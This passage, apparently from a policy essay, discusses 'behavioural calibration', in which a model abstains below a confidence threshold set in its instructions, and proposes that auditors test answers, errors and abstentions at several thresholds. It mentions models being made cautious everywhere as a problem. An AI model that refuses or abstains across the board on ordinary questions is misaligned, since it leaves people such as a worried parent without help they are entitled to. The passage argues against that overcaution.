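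A developer also doesn't have to choose one level of caution for all users. OpenAI's paper describes "behavioural calibration", in which a model abstains when its confidence falls below a threshold stated in its instructions. An auditor can test this by asking the same questions at thresholds such as 50%, 75% and 90%, and comparing the rates of right answers, errors and abstentions. A mandate that required results at several thresholds would give developers less reason to make a model cautious everywhere. A hospital could set 90%, while a consumer app could set a lower threshold and have the model give a parent its best answer, say how unsure it is, and suggest a number to call.
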